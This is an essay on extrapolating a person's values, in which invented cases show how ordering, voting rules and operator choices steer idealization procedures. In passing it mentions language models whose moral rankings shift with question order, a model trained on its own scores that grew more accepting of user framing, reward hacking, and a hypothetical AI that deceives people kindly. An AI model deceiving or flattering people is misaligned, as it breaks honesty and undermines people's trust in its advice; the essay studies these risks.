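Whoever decides which book a person reads first may also decide what she ends up valuing. In a simple model, a number from 0 to 1 measures how strongly someone favors religious devotion over scientific inquiry. Nadia, another invented person, starts at 0.5. A retreat adds 0.3 if her number is at least 0.5, because people who lean further toward inquiry get nothing out of it. A year in a laboratory subtracts 0.3 if her number is at most 0.5, because people who lean further toward devotion are unaffected.

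| Order | Start | After the first experience | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat, then laboratory | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Laboratory, then retreat | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both rows contain the same two experiences. If an AI must work out what Nadia would want after having had both, whoever chooses their order determines the answer. Alternating between them doesn't solve this problem. If we split each experience into 30 days worth 0.01 each and begin with a day at the retreat, she moves to 0.51. From then on the laboratory days have no effect, and she still ends at 0.8.

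In this model, the order matters only to someone at exactly 0.5. A person who starts at 0.6 ends at 0.9 either way, and one who starts at 0.4 ends at 0.1. But if the retreat worked on anyone at 0.4 or above and the laboratory on anyone at 0.6 or below, the order would decide the result for everyone from 0.4 to 0.6. Among real people, too, order may matter most for the undecided, who have the most use for an extrapolation. Kanwal and Tran cite research finding that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with.

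### Five tests

Five tests help to show whether an answer comes from the person or from the procedure:

1. *Order.* Does the result survive if the same changes happen in a different order?
2. *Self-approval.* Does the result rest on more than the approval of the person it produces? At 0.8 Nadia would be glad that she went on the retreat first, and at 0.2 she would be glad that she didn't.
3. *Steering.* Is it hard for whoever runs the procedure to get the answer they want?
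4. *Starting point.* Do people who start out different get different results?
5. *Answer.* Does the procedure give an answer at all?

The last two tests rule out trivial ways of passing the others. A procedure that gave everyone 0.7 would give the same result under any reordering, but that result would have nothing to do with Nadia. Nobody could steer a procedure that never gave an answer. The fourth test is disputable, because if there are facts about what is worth caring about, an ideal procedure might lead everyone to them. But the procedure would then be a way of discovering those facts, and calling it an extrapolation of Nadia's wants would be misleading.

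### What could make one procedure the right one?

Carlsmith doubts that any procedure for idealizing a person is clearly the right one. He describes people's beliefs, values and habits as "a jumbled, interconnected mess". The procedure is supposed to turn that mess into a clear set of values, so the designer has no clear set beforehand to check the result against. If people were machines with a goal written in one place, the designer could improve everything else and check that the goal had not changed.

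Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself who has full information and therefore needs a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favorite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, in patterns that compute something the actual Joe can't understand. Galaxy Joe says it's a bit like happiness, mentions abstract jazz, and admits that it probably isn't conscious. The actual Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he can see. Galaxy Joe calls this "a mistake of truly ridiculous severity". The actual Joe would agree if he went through the same improvements, but he can't tell whether they would show him something precious or turn him into an alien.

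One way to justify a procedure, such as giving the person full information, is to argue that it is the best one regardless of the person's attitudes. Someone with full information has nothing left to learn about the world, but facts mainly correct mistakes about how to get what one wants. If Nadia is torn between devotion and inquiry, she could know everything and still be torn. It is also unclear why anyone should defer to the result. People deciding whether to put down a sick dog don't ask what it would prefer if it were vastly more intelligent. A designer can add requirements, such as a vivid imagination or a calm mood, but each one is a judgment about which reactions should count.

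A designer could instead rely on Nadia's actual attitudes about how to settle her values. If these conflict, she needs a procedure for choosing a procedure, like a group that disagrees about how to vote and proposes to vote on it. This approach also lets her views about method override everything else she cares about. Suppose she wants her rival to fail and wishes she didn't want that. The procedure removes the first desire because of the second, though both are only desires. And by this standard nobody could say she had chosen badly, even if she picked a procedure that fixed her beliefs before she had learned much.

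The remaining option is to use the procedure Nadia would choose if she were idealized, but this is circular until someone says how to idealize her. A designer can't accept a procedure just because the person it produces endorses it, since brainwashing that made Nadia care only about paperclips could also make her grateful for it. There is also no natural stopping point. If ten copies of her think for a thousand years, she can still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or why they didn't have a billion years.

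### Why improve people's wants at all?

Enoch's challenge, which Sobel was answering, is more basic. It holds that people who think desires make things good have no reason to improve those desires first. Relying on actual desires gives absurd results, as with the man about to drink bleach that he believes is water. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that idealized desires always give the right results, but he thinks this is a poor reason to use them, since anyone could construct many theories that fit the same results. Other critics add that theorists seem to have decided what was good for people and then built a procedure to match.

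Enoch also considers an appeal to ordinary practice, in which people try to imagine an option more fully before they decide whether it would be good for them. He thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there are facts about value to discover. He concedes that his objection does not defeat a theorist who openly proposes to replace this confused practice with something better. An AI designer could take that position, but would then have to explain why the replacement was better.

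Sobel replies that information helps people want things as they really are. To show that this need not rig the answer, he describes a test of which ice cream flavor somebody likes best. The testers can clear her palate, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order of the flavors. They can also work double-blind, so that nobody steers the test toward a favorite. The result is better than a guess, and no one has decided it beforehand. Sobel adds that a theorist who wanted to rig the answer would be unlikely to choose full information, because it is hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

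This is a good answer when a change only gives someone a more accurate picture of her options, but it does not cover changes in what she cares about. Varying the order of the flavors works because the taster's preferences stay the same, so the effects of order cancel out and leave her real favorite. But averaging Nadia's results from the two orders gives (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, which is where she started.

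A reply from decision theory has a similar limit. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) provides a formal guarantee in favor of learning about one's own values, assuming that the learning requires giving up almost nothing. It treats a person's current utilities as revisable hypotheses about her values. That suits someone who is discovering what she cared about all along, but Nadia may have no such value to discover, because her experiences create the value she ends up with.

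Carlsmith considers a more modest defense, which is to tolerate some vagueness. Some people are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how little hair makes someone bald. Similarly, Carlsmith's possible idealized selves may disagree about a great deal, but none of the plausible ones wants to spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats. He can therefore conclude that doing so would be a mistake, without knowing which of them is the right one. This seems correct, so a procedure can be useful even if we can't find a single best one. The defense helps Nadia and Mara less, because their possible selves disagree about what they have to decide.

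### Eight procedures compared

The table applies the five tests to eight procedures. A "yes" always counts in a procedure's favor.

| Procedure | Survives reordering? | Rests on more than self-approval? | Hard to steer? | Depends on the person? | Gives an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct factual beliefs only | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unless her values are undecided |
| Full reflection | No | Barely | No | Yes | Usually |
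| Approval chain (each self approves the next change) | No | Partly | No | Barely | Yes |
| Agreement across many paths | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only where the paths agree |
| Parliament of possible selves | Depends on its rules | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vetoes without commands | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only about what to avoid |
| Unanimity | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Legitimacy rules | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Only about which routes are acceptable |

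None of the eight procedures passes every test, and Nadia's case suggests why. When the two orders give different results, a procedure can follow one order, combine the results using weights that someone must choose, or give no answer. The first two options let the operator influence the result, and the third gives Nadia no new information.

### Correcting facts

If an AI corrects only someone's factual mistakes, she ends up with the same true beliefs whatever order it corrects them in. Her values don't change, so the result doesn't depend on a changed person's approval. The answer for Mara is childlessness, but there may be no answer for Nadia, because she can be right about every fact and still be at 0.5.

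The table lists "mostly" under reordering because the order in which real people and AI systems receive information can affect their conclusions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five language models on series of trade-offs between moral principles, first in one order and then in reverse. The models' rankings changed or became inconsistent in 26 of 30 sets. In one set, the principle that Grok had ranked first out of seven fell to sixth. The models had learned nothing between the two versions, so the changes came from presentation rather than reflection. A developer who used such a model to predict what Nadia would want could get a different prediction just by rearranging the questions.

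Developers can reduce this effect without making a model harder to steer. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained to argue about moral questions, with its own scores as the reward. In the most ambiguous cases, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% afterward. But the rate at which it accepted the user's framing of a problem rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. The increase is small, but it shows that a model can improve on the first test while getting worse on the third.

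An operator can also influence people by choosing which truths to emphasize. An assistant could tell Mara a thousand true stories about contented parents and mention the discontented ones only in a statistic. Requiring it to tell her everything would prevent this in principle, but someone still has to decide what she hears first and how vividly each part is described.

### Full reflection

Full reflection also lets people revise their values. Philosophers often call its goal *reflective equilibrium*, John Rawls's term for the state someone reaches by adjusting her general principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) tested the idea with computer simulations.

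Each simulated thinker starts with opinions about some of seven sentences connected by logical arguments. The program alternately adjusts the thinker's theory and opinions to raise a score. The score is based 55% on how well the theory accounts for the opinions, 35% on how much it explains with few principles, and 10% on how close the opinions stay to the original ones. In one illustration, someone believes that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. She also believes that a judge may not frame an innocent person to save five, and that nobody may push a man in front of the trolley to save five. She then adopts the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle explains her last two judgments but conflicts with the first, which she gives up.

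Of 26,000 such starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and about 77% of those led to only one. The other 23% or so could lead to more than one, even though nothing about the thinker had changed. Paths in this model split only when two adjustments score equally well, so the simulations do not test whether the order of arguments matters. Freivogel also expects a single result to be less common in real cases, which may involve more than a hundred sentences instead of seven.

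Different starting opinions mattered more. Freivogel compared 2,444 pairs of thinkers who faced the same arguments and each reached a single endpoint. Only 27% of the pairs reached the same endpoint. Reflection does better on the fourth test because of this. The results were also far from arbitrary, since in a typical set of arguments about 870 starting points led to just 22 endpoints. Yet in all 30 sets that Freivogel examined this way, every sentence appeared in at least one endpoint and its negation in another. Someone who wanted a particular answer to one question could therefore find a starting point that led to it.

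The operator's settings also affect how much people seem to agree. When Freivogel gave more weight to simple theories that explain a lot, more pairs of thinkers ended up with compatible opinions. Agreement across a whole group, which CEV needs, may be harder to reach than agreement between pairs. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used a different model, in which every individual is certain to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

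Freivogel's score gives only a tenth of its weight to a person's original opinions, though a defender could still object to the word "barely" in the table. The rest of the score measures how well her present theory and opinions fit together and how good the theory is. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* lists reflective equilibrium alongside AI systems that hack their own rewards, because in both the standard for stopping refers to the process itself. The comparison is harsh, but Nadia's two endpoints show the resemblance. She could have a coherent outlook at 0.8 or at 0.2, and neither would give her a reason to go back.

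AI systems that reflect could face the same problem. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) links self-improvement in AI systems that become more coherent to formal models of reflective equilibrium, which describe where such a process might end. An AI that worked out Nadia's values this way might settle on one stable result and never find the others.

### Approval chains

A designer who worried about large changes could require each self to approve the next one. Stuart Armstrong describes how this might go wrong for him. He begins by wanting to value other people more. Once he is more altruistic, he wants to go further, so he makes himself perfectly altruistic toward humans and more altruistic toward animals. The next Armstrong wonders why he should value humans above animals at all. Each self approves of the change it makes, but the original Armstrong did not ask to become someone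 who sees no difference between a person and an animal.

Nadia's scale shows how far such a chain can drift. If each self approves any change of up to 0.1, she can move from 0.5 to 0.9 in four steps, with each self approving the next. But the first Nadia would have rejected 0.9, because it is 0.4 from where she began. Four steps in the other direction, approved in the same way, would have taken her to 0.1. Whoever proposes the steps can therefore move her, or anyone else, anywhere on the scale. The chain does involve more than the endpoint's approval of itself, which is why its entry in the table is "partly", but it doesn't include the first self's approval of the result.

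Giving the first self a veto over the endpoint would keep Nadia from ever moving more than 0.1, which would make the chain pointless. Letting the last self try to persuade the first is more promising. One reply in *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death* suggests limiting their conversation to text, and to if-then statements with probabilities, so that the later self can't win by brainwashing. This resembles Yudkowsky's measure of distance, which depends on how hard it would be to explain a want to the present person. According to the same reply, later selves who had given up racism probably wouldn't convince many racists, so the safeguard might block a change that most people would welcome.

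Another reader objects that CEV is about what people would want if they were much smarter, not about carrying out what they think they want now. A smarter Armstrong might foresee the end of the chain and refuse to start. But he would still have to judge that end by some values, and if he became smarter in stages, those values could change too.

Extrapolation is easier to defend when it involves only a few steps. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggests that people could begin with small steps, such as removing the danger of catastrophe, and let each improved self work out the next step. Someone who is exhausted and frightened has good reason to trust a rested and safe version of herself. The reader adds that this approach loses its value soon after people fix the most obvious problems, and that even the early steps may change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

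### Agreement across many paths

An AI could simulate many paths and act only on wants that appear in nearly all of them. Nadia at 0.8 and Nadia at 0.2 presumably both want to be healthy and to have honest friends. If she keeps those wants after the retreat, after the laboratory, and after both in either order, they probably depend little on the order the operator chose. Requiring agreement across paths is therefore one of the better procedures, but an AI can't use it to determine whether she should choose devotion or inquiry.

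An operator who wanted an answer on that too could lower the standard to a majority, and would then gain control over it. In Nadia's model, the first experience decides everything. If an AI simulates *r* retreats and *l* laboratory years in random order, the share of paths that end in devotion is

*r* / (*r* + *l*).

With one retreat and one laboratory year on the list, the paths divide equally. If the operator adds a second retreat, two thirds of them lead to devotion. If the standard were 90%, the operator would need nine retreats for each laboratory year, which someone would be more likely to notice. A high standard makes the result harder to steer but leaves more questions unanswered. Somebody also still has to decide which experiences belong on the list, including, for Mara, how many of the simulated lives contain a child.

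*Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes that AI should support human flourishing by helping many people pursue different goals, without assuming that flourishing leads to a coherent endpoint. This avoids promising an answer that may not exist, but an assistant would still need some way to advise a person whose possible selves have different goals.

### A parliament of possible selves

A parliament would let those selves bargain. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) proposed one for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates trade support on different issues before they vote. Someone who gives egoism a 90% chance of being right and utilitarianism 10% might live selfishly but donate part of his income to a cause utilitarians consider especially important. Bostrom called the idea "a kind of metaphor" and admitted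 that it left much undecided.

Newberry and Ord (2021) filled in some of the details in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Their delegates bargain as though a lottery will choose the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Because even a small minority could win, the majority has a reason to compromise. The parliament then adopts the option with the most votes, even though the delegates expected a lottery.

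Their main example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry:

| Kira's credence | Moral view | Acceptable meals |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Only human welfare matters | Pork pie |
| 30% | Vertebrates' welfare matters too | Linguine |
| 10% | All animals' welfare matters | Curry |
| 20% | Eating pork is always wrong | Linguine or curry |

If Kira follows her most probable view, she eats the pork pie. If she picks the meal most likely to be acceptable, she eats the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being acceptable. Newberry and Ord think their own parliament would probably settle on the curry, because none of the delegates strongly objects to it. They point out that the other two methods are also parliaments, with different voting rules. Kira's beliefs are the same in all three cases, so the different results come only from the voting rules.

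Replacing moral theories with possible selves, as Muehlhauser and Williamson suggested for CEV, creates a further problem in allocating seats. Unlike the probability that a moral theory is true, the probability that Mara becomes a parent depends on what the parliament decides. If the AI expects her to stay childless, her later childless self gets nearly all the seats and votes for childlessness, but if it expects to persuade her to have a child, her later parent self gets them and votes for the child. Giving every possible self one seat doesn't solve this, because an operator could give parenthood three votes by listing a mother of one, a mother of two and an adoptive mother separately.

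The order of the votes can matter as well. Newberry and Ord show that majority voting can go round in a circle. Here is the same pattern with three people whom Nadia might become:

| Possible self | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | Monastery | Laboratory | Family |
| Scientist | Laboratory | Family | Monastery |
| Parent | Family | Monastery | Laboratory |

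The monastery beats the laboratory by two votes to one, the laboratory beats family life, and family life beats the monastery. If the parliament votes on two options and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever decides the order of the votes can pick Nadia's future.

Voting on everything at once removes this way of steering the result. Newberry and Ord accept that considering all of a person's life decisions together would avoid inconsistent choices, but say it would be too complicated to give much practical guidance. An AI might manage more of it than a person could, but it would still need rules for allotting seats and counting votes. Newberry and Ord compare finding the best rules to solving the problem of ideal government.

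### Vetoes, shared rules and open options

Possible selves can agree more easily on what to prevent. If an AI lets them veto outcomes but not command them, it can protect Nadia from outcomes that both her devout and her scientific selves would dread, such as losing the ability to think clearly. The order of her experiences doesn't matter as long as the selves from both orders can object. An operator still has some control because they decide which selves have a veto and which options to present. If the list of options is as short as Mara's, a veto amounts to a command. The unanimity rule is stricter and often leaves only inaction.

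A designer could also openly fix some limits, whatever anyone's extrapolated self would say. *Position* (2026) argues for a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because people need these for almost any goal. If an AI following CEV concluded that idealized humanity would approve of some kindly deception, it would deceive people, but an AI with this floor would not. The floor deliberately fails the fourth test, since it is the same for everyone. That seems less troubling than a hidden choice about the order of a simulation, because people can see the rule and argue about it. The floor still isn't completely neutral, since *Position* says that honesty and lawfulness, unlike accuracy and competence, are not guaranteed to follow from extrapolation.

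Legitimacy rules, which judge how a change came about, would accept either of Nadia's routes if nobody deceived her and she could stop at any time. They fail the first test even if Nadia, rather than the operator, sets the answer by choosing an order knowing what each would do to her. At 0.5 she has no preference to base that choice on, so something trivial could decide it. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that the wording and order of questions affect the preferences people express. An assistant that listed the retreat before the laboratory might determine her choice without breaking any rule about lies or pressure.

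An AI could respond to this uncertainty by keeping Nadia's options open. Kanwal and Tran define *empowerment* as how strongly a person's actions influence the states she can reach in future, including her future beliefs and preferences. By this measure, a choice can narrow Nadia's future even if it removes none of her physical options. At 0.5 she could still become more devout or more committed to inquiry, but after either experience the other no longer affects her.

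So while Nadia is undecided, the AI should put off both the retreat and the laboratory. She may lose little by waiting. Mara can wait too, but pregnancy becomes less likely as she gets older, so waiting enough years will largely determine whether she has a child.
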